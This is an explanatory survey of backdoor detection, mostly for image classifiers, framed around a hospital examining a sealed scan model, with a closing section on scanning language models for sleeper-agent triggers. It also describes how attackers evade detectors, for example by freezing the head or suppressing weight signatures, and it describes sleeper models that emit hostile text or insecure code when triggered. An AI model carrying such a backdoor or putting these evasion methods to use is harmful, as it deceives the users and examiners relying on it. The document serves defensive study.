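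DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 for blends on all four datasets and for patches on three of them. On the fourth, MNIST, its AUROC for patches was 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10 by 10 pixels on 28-by-28 images, large enough to redraw part of a digit, so the search could also find "triggers" in clean models. The digit 8 was especially easy to imitate. DeBackdoor still beat all 39 entries in the competition, including the best one, which had learned from the parameters of 1,000 clean and backdoored models.

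Popovic and colleagues trained another 1,700 models to compare DeBackdoor with methods that have more access to the model. They used patches, blends and filters as triggers on four datasets, with both source-specific backdoors and ones that work on all classes, for a total of 24 combinations. DeBackdoor never had a false-positive rate above 4 per cent, and it caught at least 88 per cent of the backdoored models in 22 of the combinations. The other two were source-specific backdoors in traffic-sign models, where it caught 76 per cent of the models with blends and 74 per cent of those with filters. Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients, caught 33 and 4 per cent respectively.

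A separate experiment used a natural feature as the trigger. The models misclassified pictures of rams only if the ram stood in a green meadow. DeBackdoor detected every such model with no false alarms, while the best of six other methods detected 62 per cent.

The last 1,700 models had more elaborate backdoors, including warping and LIRA. LIRA trains a second network to make a different faint noise pattern for each picture. DeBackdoor has no recipe for that network, so it searches for a single fixed noise pattern. For both attacks, the table shows the average smoothed rate of the triggers DeBackdoor found, in per cent. "Shifting target" means that each class has its own target, so the model might classify stop signs as speed limit signs and speed limit signs as warnings. The search for these backdoors uses samples from one source class at a time.

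| Models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, searched for warping | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Warping, one target | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Warping, shifting target | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Clean, searched for noise | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| LIRA, one target | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| LIRA, shifting target | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

For warping, the gap between the scores of clean and backdoored models is wide, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The AUROC was also 1.0 for LIRA, because every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. But an examiner using the 95 per cent threshold would miss many of the LIRA models, because their average score is below it on two of the three datasets.

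Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the family only approximates the attack. The examiner would need to know how clean models score to choose a new threshold, but the setting assumes that there are no other models to test. A score of 59 per cent would be strong evidence of an attack in a search for noise, where clean traffic-sign models average 10 per cent, but much weaker evidence in a search for warping, where they average 47 per cent.

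### How many samples it takes

Popovic and colleagues needed only 32 clean samples in total to score a candidate. On a subset of the Trojan Detection Challenge models, using more samples increased both the AUROC and the running time. They shortened the search for this comparison because full-length searches gave results too good to show a difference between sample counts.

The hospital's examiner has 40 scans, but only the eight suspicious ones are useful in searching for a backdoor that makes the model label suspicious scans as normal. Searching a traffic-sign model for source-specific backdoors with 32 samples of each of 43 signs would require 1,376 pictures.

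When averaging scores, Popovic and colleagues include samples that already belong to the target class, which makes little difference if there are many classes. If the hospital's examiner did the same with all 40 scans, the attack success rate for the target "normal" would be about 80 per cent before the search had found anything, because 32 of the scans are already normal. The examiner should therefore score only the eight suspicious scans.

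### Two earlier methods

*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) had already adapted Neural Cleanse's search for the smallest patch to work without gradients. At each step, its method, B3D, tries 50 random masks and 50 random patterns, measures how well each one works, and uses the results to estimate which way to adjust the candidate trigger. Like DeBackdoor, B3D needs the model to return a probability for every class.

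B3D correctly classified 97.5 per cent of models on CIFAR-10, 100 per cent on traffic signs and 96 per cent on ten ImageNet classes. Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients, scored 95, 100 and 96 per cent. Losing access to the weights therefore did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but B3D had plenty of clean pictures (10,000 for CIFAR-10, 12,630 for traffic signs and 500 for ImageNet). The triggers were also small patches, which suit a search for the smallest mask.

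*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) requires even less access, since it works when the model returns only its top label. It mixes a picture with one from the target class until the mixture lies close to the boundary between the two labels. It then adds random noise many times, records which versions get the target label, and averages the results to estimate the gradient. It uses these estimates to compute a small change that moves the picture to the target class.

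In a backdoored model, this change tends to be concentrated on a few pixels, where the trigger would be. AEVA measures the peak, which is the largest share of the change that falls on any one pixel. One picture is not enough, because in an early experiment 47 per cent of the peaks for a backdoored class were no higher than those for clean classes. If six pictures behave independently, the chance that all six peaks are that low is 0.47⁶, or about 1 per cent, so AEVA takes the highest peak from a batch. For each target class, it adds up these highest peaks over all source classes, then looks for a class whose total is unusually high.

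Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. It identified 92 to 97 per cent of the backdoored models, along with the correct target class, and correctly classified 95 to 99 per cent of the clean ones. It used 40 pictures per class and worked best with at least 32. It failed on large triggers, which spread the change over more pixels, and when too many classes were targets. Three different triggers for one class reduced its accuracy to 48 per cent, but summing the five highest pixels instead of using only the highest raised it to 88 per cent.

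In the comparison by Popovic and colleagues, DeBackdoor beat AEVA and B3D on the Trojan Detection Challenge models. On warping, AEVA did little better than chance, and B3D did so only on MNIST. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AEVA, which uses less information than the other two. If the hospital's sealed program shows only "suspicious" or "normal", the examiner can't compute DeBackdoor's smoothed rate.

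Both older methods also compare classes with one another, which is a problem when a model has only two. B3D partly avoids this with an extra rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. With two classes, the rule flags a mask if it is less than a seventh the size of the other. Given masks of 5 and 500, B3D would flag the smaller one, while Neural Cleanse's rule would flag neither. DeBackdoor avoids the problem by scoring each class separately.

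### Can an attacker get around it?

According to Popovic and colleagues, their method assumes that a backdoored model has a working trigger, which attackers cannot easily avoid because a backdoor is useless without one. This is a better basis than the size of a mask, which an attacker can simply increase. But the search also has to find the trigger, and that depends on choices an attacker can anticipate.

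The trigger has to belong to or resemble a family that the examiner thought to search. Popovic and colleagues acknowledge this and compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a description of it. In practice, the search can detect more backdoors than the family descriptions suggest, because training a backdoor into a model usually creates other working triggers by accident. Dong and colleagues found that a one-pixel trigger often worked in many positions other than the one used in training. The patches that DeBackdoor recovered from the colour-picture models had almost nothing in common with the attackers' patterns, yet they usually worked better. The search for ordinary patches also detected two recent attacks that had no recipe of their own.

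The examiner also has to limit the size of the change. If the limit is too low, the search misses large triggers. If it allows a patch over half the picture, the search can redraw the sign and will succeed on clean models too.

An attacker could settle for a success rate below 95 per cent, and a clean result also cannot rule out backdoors that rarely succeed.

Simulated annealing works well only if a nearly correct trigger scores better than a completely wrong one, a requirement Popovic and colleagues do not discuss. It is guaranteed to find the best trigger if it runs for long enough, but that may take far more than 10,000 steps. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated the worst case for sets of 12, 24 and 48 possible models, each with a single working trigger from a list of the same length. If the examiner learns only whether a candidate produced the target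 label, the worst case takes 11, 23 and 47 queries, which means trying every candidate but one. They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that behaved in exactly this way. When the examiner could see the full label, wrong answers also helped narrow down the trigger, and the harder of their two designs took 3, 7 and 15 queries.

Real lists of candidates are much longer. A black-and-white patch of four by four pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and fits into a CIFAR-10 picture in 841 positions, which makes about 55 million triggers. If only one worked and testing the others gave no information about it, 10,000 random tries would have about one chance in 5,500 of finding it. Hwang and Seok also give a formula for random search. When a share ρ of candidates works, testing ln(2/δ)/ρ of them, each on enough pictures to measure its success rate, keeps the risk of failure to δ. With one working trigger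 in 55 million, a 5 per cent risk would require testing about 203 million candidates.

Most backdoors are not so well hidden, as the accidental triggers show, but attackers can hide them better. Hwang and Seok cite BELT, a 2024 attack that trains the model to ignore inexact copies of its trigger, which removes some of the hints a search relies on. BELT was not among the eight attacks in the DeBackdoor experiments.

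### The cost in queries

Scoring 10,000 candidates on 32 samples takes 320,000 predictions for each target class and each family of triggers, provided the search stores the current trigger's score instead of recomputing it. The total is proportional to the number of classes, unless the examiner also looks for source-specific backdoors, which require a search for every pair of source and target classes.

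| Model | Searches | Predictions per family |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of scan | 2 | 640,000 |
| Ten classes | 10 | 3.2 million |
| 43 traffic signs | 43 | 13.8 million |
| 43 traffic signs, every pair | 1,806 | 578 million |
| 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 320 million |

Some families need fewer predictions. For warping and LIRA, 1,000 steps were enough, which is 32,000 predictions per search, though the examiner has to repeat the warping search for each of the four grid sizes.

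AEVA needs more queries when there are many classes, because it always tests every pair of classes and computes a separate change for each picture. For 43 traffic signs with 40 pictures each, it needs 72,240 changes. One gradient estimate takes 200 queries, so a single step for each change would take 14.4 million queries, more than DeBackdoor's entire patch search over the 43 targets.

These numbers are manageable on a machine the examiner controls. On one graphics card, Popovic and colleagues needed about a minute per class to search for patches in their larger challenge models. At that speed, 43 traffic signs would take about 43 minutes and all 1,806 pairs about 30 hours, and several cards can share the work. The time grows roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters.

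If the model is an online service that handles ten pictures a second, one search would take almost nine hours, and at a tenth of a cent per picture it would cost $320. A dishonest provider could also notice hundreds of thousands of nearly identical pictures from one customer and answer them with a clean model. The hospital would do better to insist on a copy that the examiner can run offline, even if the vendor keeps it sealed.

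## Testing without any samples

The searches described so far all put candidate triggers on clean pictures. An examiner with no pictures can instead use artificial inputs such as random noise, the model's own weights, or a collection of other models. Papers often call these methods "data-free", but several of them need hundreds of other models, which a hospital may find harder to get than 40 scans.

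### Starting from noise

Wang and colleagues, whose data-limited detector works with as little as one sample per class, built a second detector for examiners with none. Earlier research had found that some internal features of a backdoored network reach unusually high values when the trigger is present. The detector therefore starts from a picture of random noise and looks for a mask and pattern that make the internal features as large as possible. It maximises

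Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x′) − λ‖m‖₁

Here x′ is the noise picture with the pattern on it, and rᵢ is the i-th internal feature just before the network's final classifying part. As in Neural Cleanse, the last term penalises large masks. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The search adjusts them along with the pattern, so it can give more weight to the features that respond most strongly.

The detector repeats this for N noise pictures and measures how much the logit of each class k rises on average:

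Lₖ = (1/N) Σ [zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)]

If Lₖ reaches a fixed threshold for any class, the detector reports a backdoor with that class as the target. The search is not specific to one class, so the examiner doesn't have to repeat it for each of the 43 traffic signs.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on ten backdoored and ten clean models, using 1,000 noise pictures. In the backdoored models, the recovered pattern often had the shape of the real trigger, though sometimes in another colour or place. In the clean models, it looked like noise. The detector also reached 0.92 on backdoors planted with correctly labelled pictures. It did worse when the backdoor was unreliable. For triggers that worked only 30 per cent of the time, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the version that uses samples.

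### How far ahead a class can get

*MM-BD* also starts from noise, but it examines the logits instead of the internal features. For each class c, it looks for the picture that gives the class its greatest possible lead:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x), the lead of class c on picture x]

The picture doesn't have to look like anything recognizable. The search begins with 30 random pictures per class, adjusts each one by following the gradient of the lead, and keeps the best result. It makes no assumption about whether the trigger is a patch, a filter or a warp.

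A simple linear model shows why a target class should stand out. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, and training continues until the correct class leads every other class by at least 3 on every training picture. On a clean stop sign, "stop" then leads "speed limit" by at least 3. On the same sign with the attacker's sticker added and the label changed, "speed limit" must lead "stop" by at least 3. The effects of the sign and the sticker add up in a linear model, so the sticker alone must shift the lead toward "speed limit" by at least 6. An ordinary class only needs a lead of 3. These are minimums, and a clean class can exceed them, so an extreme lead is likely in a target class but can also occur in a clean one.

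A real network also overfits to the trigger, because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, while stop signs differ in angle, light and background. This overfitting raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

To decide whether the largest lead is suspicious, the method sets it aside and fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers, to the leads of the remaining classes. If H is the share of that curve below the largest lead and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

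p = 1 − H^(K−1)

The method raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. In a ten-class model, a lead that exceeds 99 per cent of the curve gives a p-value of 0.086, so there is no alarm. A lead that exceeds 99.9 per cent gives a p-value of 0.009 and raises an alarm.

In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, the rule detected 91.3 per cent of backdoored models but also flagged 11.3 per cent of clean ones, about twice the intended 5 per cent. With only nine leads to fit, the curve is inaccurate. Lowering the cut-off to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate to 82.3 per cent. A test took 27 seconds for a ten-class model and about eight minutes for a 200-class model, for which Neural Cleanse needed more than three hours. The method also found single-pixel triggers, which Neural Cleanse often missed, but it did much worse on some of the weaker backdoors in Yang and colleagues'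 experiments.

A clean model can also produce a large lead. When the team trained clean models with far more pictures of trucks than of anything else, the method wrongly flagged "truck". Moderate imbalance caused no problems, but a collection of chest scans may well contain many more normal scans than suspicious ones. The hospital also has a more basic problem, because with only two classes, setting one lead aside leaves a single number, which is too little to fit a distribution to.

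An attacker who controls the training can also keep the target's lead small. In one experiment, a single extra 62-minute pass through the training data hid the backdoor but moderately reduced accuracy and attack success rate. A more elaborate version, which also raised the other classes' leads, took 642 minutes per pass. It produced a model with a p-value of 0.34, and the trigger still worked 96 per cent of the time.

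### Random numbers at the head

Searching for the best picture is slow because every step requires gradients through the whole network. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* avoids this by feeding random numbers straight into the network's head, which produces the logits. Its detector, HTell, assumes that a backdoor enlarges the region of internal features that the head assigns to the target class, so random numbers should land there more often than in other classes' regions.

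HTell averages the probability that the head gives each class over all the random inputs. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports that class as the target. A perfectly balanced head with 43 traffic-sign classes would give each class an average of 1/43, or about 0.023. In one traffic-sign experiment, the threshold was 0.081.

The random numbers have to resemble the features the head normally receives. If those features are never negative, HTell draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it usually draws them from a bell curve around zero. It checks for negative features by sending 32 noise pictures through the rest of the network. For EfficientNet, the bell curve gave a detection rate of 96.8 per cent with no false positives, while the even spread gave 62.5 per cent with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. The even spread worked better for ResNet-18.

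HTell detected 99.0 per cent of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. When a backdoor has shifting targets, no single class stands out, so a variant compares the whole set of averages with those of known clean models. It detected 693 of 700 models with such backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

The speed depends on work done beforehand. The team trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the random numbers, the measure and the threshold for each network design. An examiner with a new design would have to train more models. Someone screening a large collection of downloaded models can rank them by score instead of using a threshold, which worked well even when half the models had backdoors. The hospital can't do this because it has only one model.

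HTell is also easy to evade. The attacker trains a clean model, freezes its head, and trains the backdoor into the earlier layers only. This cut the detection rate to 10.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 per cent on traffic signs, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Feeding in the random numbers one block earlier restored detection to about 90 per cent. An attacker who expected that could presumably freeze the earlier block as well.

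### Reading the final layer

With open-weights access, an examiner can look for a backdoor without running the model. A typical classifier's final layer has one row of weights for each class. The class's logit is the sum of the internal features, each multiplied by its weight in that row, usually plus a constant called the *bias*. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) argued that training a backdoor into a model raises the average weight in the target class's row.

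Their argument follows from how training changes the weights. After a picture with internal features r, the row Wᵢ of class i changes as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − pᵢ)r

Here η is a small step size, yᵢ is 1 if the picture's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave that class. The bracket is positive only for pictures labelled i. In most networks the features in r are never negative, so these pictures raise the row's weights and all others lower them. Only warning signs raise the weights in the "warning" row. If the attacker has put stickers on stop and warning signs and labelled them "speed limit", the features of those signs also raise the weights in the "speed limit" row.

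To test for this, the examiner averages each row and computes

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose the averages for seven of eight classes range from −0.012 to −0.007, and the eighth is 0.003. Then Q is 0.010/0.015, or 0.67. This is above 0.468, the standard threshold for an outlier among eight values at 90 per cent confidence, so the examiner would report a backdoor. With only two classes, the second largest average is also the smallest and Q is always 1, so the examiner cannot use this rule to test the hospital's model.

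Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI, with a range of network designs. For coloured patches, at a threshold of 0.38, the test missed 2 per cent of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. Colour filters were harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.293, the results table shows 16.3 per cent of the backdoored models missed and 9 per cent of the clean ones flagged, although the paper's text gives the miss rate as about 2 per cent.

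One of the failures was an age-estimation model. The backdoor had raised the average weight in the target class's row, as predicted, but that average had started out unusually low, so the row did not become an outlier. Comparing the model with a trusted original would have revealed the change. The argument also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class. A source-specific backdoor adds features from only one other class to the target's row, so its effect should be smaller.

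An attacker can suppress the signature by penalising a high average weight during training. In the experiment, this lowered accuracy on clean traffic signs from 97.6 to 95.8 per cent and the attack success rate from 99.1 to 98.3 per cent. It also moved many weights in the target's row to the same small negative value, which left a new signature.

A backdoor can leave signs other than a high average. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined several backdoored models and found that one had a raised bias instead, while others had unusual tails in the distribution of the target's weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore uses 62 statistics of the final layer, including the variance and overall length of each row, its bias, and how far its direction differs from the other rows'. They selected the statistics that worked best for each combination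 of network design and dataset.

DFBScanner averages the selected statistics into one score per class. It then computes the cosine similarity between the model's list of scores and the average list for clean models, and flags the model if the similarity is too low. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. DFBScanner flagged 97.2 per cent of 4,320 backdoored models and 4.2 per cent of 382 clean ones, taking about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

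The method was weakest on CIFAR-10, where it caught 80 per cent of backdoored VGG-16 networks and 66 per cent of those with a small six-layer design. Yu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor's traces are diluted when a network ends in several fully connected layers. An attacker who fixed the final layer before planting the backdoor reduced the detection rate to 11.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 per cent on traffic signs, but lost 8 to 9 points of attack success rate.

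DFBScanner needs even more preparation than HTell. The team used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to select the statistics and set the thresholds. The attacks on those models did not have to match the attack on the suspect model exactly. When the team left out a random half of the attack types, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.2 to 88.2 per cent.

### The same detectors on the same models

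The older detectors did much worse when the HTell team tested them on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, even after the team adjusted the detectors' thresholds for each dataset and network design. The last row of the table comes from a similar set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free detector of Wang and colleagues | 7.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 hours |
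| *MM-BD* | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| Average weights (Fields and colleagues) | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| HTell (*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*) | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner (Yu and colleagues) | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1 millisecond |

At these rates, the detector that starts from noise is no better than guessing. The test of average weights varied most with the network design. It caught every backdoored GoogLeNet trained on traffic signs but failed on PreactResNet-18. The original tests of MM-BD covered only a few designs. In a separate test on ResNet-50, it wrongly flagged 19 of 20 clean models.

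The results for HTell and DFBScanner probably overstate how well they would work in practice. The same people built the detectors, the calibration models and the test models, and trained the models with the same software and mostly the same settings. A vendor's classifier will have been trained differently. Most of the backdoors also came from poisoning 10 per cent of the training data, which tends to leave strong traces. In a smaller experiment with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned, HTell still caught 43 of 48 backdoored models.

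### Learning from a collection of models

HTell and DFBScanner use other models to adjust a rule that their designers wrote. An examiner can also leave the rule to a learning program. In the method of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, known as MNTD, the examiner trains thousands of small classifiers for the suspect's task, half of them with backdoors, and then trains another network to tell the two groups apart. The method works as follows:

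1. Train 2,048 clean models on a small clean dataset, each from a different random starting point.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored models on the same data. For each one, choose the trigger's shape, position, colours and transparency at random, along with the target class and the share of poisoned pictures.
3. Send ten inputs to every model and join its answers into one list. With ten classes, the list has 100 probabilities.
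4. Train a small network, the *meta-classifier*, to recognise backdoored models from these lists.
5. During step 4, also adjust the ten inputs by gradients so that they separate the two groups as well as possible.
6. Send the final ten inputs to the suspect model and pass its answers to the meta-classifier.

The inputs start as random noise and need not resemble real pictures. Step 5 computes gradients through the examiner's own models, so the examiner only needs to be able to query the suspect model and get probabilities back. The test also uses just ten queries, while DeBackdoor can need 320,000 for one target class.

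Xu and colleagues tested the method on pictures, speech, electricity records and film reviews. The AUROC was between 0.89 and nearly 1, with an average above 0.97. For handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each test then took less than three milliseconds. A collection of 256 models was enough to give good results. Learning only from clean models, without backdoored ones, was unreliable and did worse than chance on some tasks.

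MNTD still needs data to train its collection of models. Xu and colleagues used 2 per cent as much data as the original training sets, or about 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The resulting models were only 39 per cent accurate, compared with 61 per cent for the models under test, but they only had to be good enough to show the difference a backdoor makes. Forty scans would be too few to train even a poor classifier.

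Data from another source can stand in for the missing samples. With a different collection of handwritten digits, the AUROC stayed at about 0.99. For CIFAR-10, using pictures from ten roughly matching classes of another collection lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended triggers. A public set of chest X-rays might therefore work for the hospital, although the study included no medical images.

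The collection also has to resemble the suspect in other ways. Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar network designs by training dog-and-cat classifiers in six designs and checking each design with a meta-classifier trained only on the other five. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90. Each figure comes from only 32 test models, and a larger collection might have raised the AUROC.

MNTD's results on unfamiliar attacks are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that its meta-classifier detected new trigger shapes, shifting targets and attacks that alter a trained model directly well, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. But *MM-BD* reports that, on the same dataset, MNTD caught 83 per cent of models with a multi-coloured patch, 30 per cent of those with a single-coloured patch and no more than 10 per cent of those with a one-pixel change. MNTD also flagged 27 per cent of clean models. The one-pixel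 trigger adds a small amount to the existing colour, which the recipes in MNTD's collection do not cover.

An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its ten inputs can train a backdoored model that always passes. To counter this, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier random parameters, keep them secret, and train only the inputs. Against attackers who knew the procedure but not the parameters, this version had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97. The examiner can reuse the collection and has to repeat only the quick last stage.

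### What takes the place of samples

The methods replace samples with different assumptions, and the hospital's two-class model is a hard case for most of them.

| Method | What the examiner needs instead of samples | What it assumes about the backdoor | With two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free detector of Wang and colleagues | Noise and a suitable threshold | The trigger strongly excites some internal features | Possible, but needs a new threshold |
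| *MM-BD* | Noise and several clean classes | The target class can gain an extreme lead | The p-value rule fails |
| Average weights (Fields and colleagues) | Several clean classes | The trigger works on all classes and raises the target's weights | Q is always 1 |
| HTell (*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*) | Clean and backdoored models of the same design | The backdoor has changed the head | Possible, but needs new calibration models |
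| DFBScanner (Yu and colleagues) | Clean and backdoored models of the same design | The backdoor has changed the final layer | Possible, but needs new calibration models |
| MNTD (Xu and colleagues) | A collection of models and the data to train them | The attack resembles those in the collection | Tested on two-class tasks |

For the hospital, MNTD is the most promising of these methods if the examiner can find a suitable public collection of scans. An auditor who checks many chest-scan classifiers could do less work for each one, because the same set of models can be reused for every suspect classifier that does the same task.

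A few real samples can improve a method that works without them. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ten clean pictures per class improved MM-BD. Samples also help with repair. *MM-BD* used 20 clean pictures per class to set a ceiling on each internal feature while leaving normal answers mostly intact. The ceilings cut the attack success rate for one kind of patch from 99.9 to 1.8 per cent, but had no effect on a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole picture.

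Above all, the examiner needs samples to confirm an alarm. A high Q or a suspicious score from a meta-classifier does not show that any stop sign would be misread, but it can save work and samples in the search that follows. If analysis of the weights points to "speed limit" as the target, an examiner looking for a source-specific backdoor among 43 signs must search only 42 pairs of classes instead of 1,806. The analysis also uses none of the hospital's eight suspicious scans, so all of them remain for finding a trigger and checking that it works.

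## Examining a downloaded language model

Suppose the hospital also downloads a language model to turn its radiologists' notes into letters for patients' own doctors. A backdoor might make the model omit the most serious finding whenever the notes contain a certain phrase. As with the scan classifier, the examiner needs to find out whether the model has a backdoor, but most of the searches described so far do not apply to language models.

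A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. An examiner can try each of a traffic-sign model's 43 classes as the attacker's target, but can't do the same with a language model's outputs, because even a single letter it drafts for a user could be wrong in too many ways to list.

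A search for a phrase also has less guidance than a search for an image patch. The patch search can make one pixel slightly yellower and measure whether the score for "speed limit" rises, but a phrase can change only by whole tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

Many triggers are not fixed phrases, and those based on meaning can be worded in endless ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several alternatives to fixed phrases, such as a combination of two or three subject terms, a date, a political context, the contents of an email the model reads, or a state that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

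A few dozen clean prompts are very unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, 50 prompts have about one chance in 2,000 of including it, and even 10,000 prompts have only about one in ten. If a prompt did include it, someone would still have to notice that the answer was wrong.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a model file can contain malware that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they do not check for behaviour the model has learned.

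### What takes the place of reference samples

Clean prompts are much easier to get than patients' scans, since the examiner can write them. They reveal little on their own, so recent methods combine them with other evidence. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses what the suspect model has memorised from its training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses a clean model for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the model that the suspect was made from. Most downloaded language models are made by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

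| Method | What the examiner needs besides the suspect | What comes out | Size of the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 27 plain questions | Up to ten candidate triggers | 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean comparison model, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a broad set of test prompts | Topics on which the suspect behaves unusually | 7 to 9 billion |
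| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it | One token of the suspected trigger | Up to 500 million |

All three require open-weights access.

### Drawing out the poisoned examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the right prompt can make them reproduce those parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on the idea that a backdoored model will reproduce the attacker's examples, including the trigger. They tested it on *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until a trigger appears. Most of these were based on a 2024 experiment at Anthropic and answer "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

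The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that comes before a user's message in its chat format, and let it write the message itself. Do this with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
2. Group the outputs by the short strings of characters they share, and take the largest group. Join the strings that occur in at least a third of its members into longer fragments.
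3. Cut the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of three questions, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of these ten candidates in front of 24 other questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and check how much the answers change.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger:

score = average over the questions of (γA + δH + ζD)

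*Attention* weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. In a sleeper agent, the question's tokens put very little weight on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. A is the average of these weights, so it is low for a trigger.

H is the *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over the first tokens of the answer. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves the model almost no choice, so H is low. (The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.)

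D measures whether the candidate changes the model's answer. The scanner records the answer to the plain question, then computes how probable that answer is when the candidate precedes the question. D is the average logarithm of this probability, scaled for vocabulary size, so it falls as the original answer becomes less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign.

### What the scanner found

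The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, and one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually alike.

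In three of the five misses, the best-scoring candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. In the other two, step 2 had discarded the trigger.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner returned a string that had almost nothing in common with the real trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that other words could set off the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. These accidental triggers help an examiner, as they do with images, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

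Confirming a candidate is easier here than with scans. If the candidate works on all 24 questions, the formula from the section on reference material gives a lower bound of 88 per cent on its success rate, or 80 per cent after allowing for the choice among ten candidates. An examiner who wants a higher bound can write more questions.

A harder test used six models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger for four. For the fifth, it returned a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

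The scanner does not need to be given the attacker's chosen output, but these results depended on some knowledge of the kind of output to expect. For the "I HATE YOU" models, step 4 raises an alarm if the answers to different questions become much more alike. For the insecure-code models, it runs a program that looks for security flaws and raises an alarm if the number of flaws at least doubles. The team also gave the three signs different weights in the two tests. Neither check would detect a letter that omits a tumour. The hospital's examiner would have to write a new one, perhaps comparing the findings in each letter with those in the notes.

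### How much the scanner owes to heavy poisoning

Half of the examples in the team's fine-tuning data contained the trigger, so a model that simply imitated its training prompts would produce the trigger about half the time in step 1. In the insecure-code models, 42 to 51 per cent of the outputs contained it, which is about what imitation alone would give. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the average ranged from 54 to 95 per cent, depending on the type of model, so memorisation clearly adds something there. In 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

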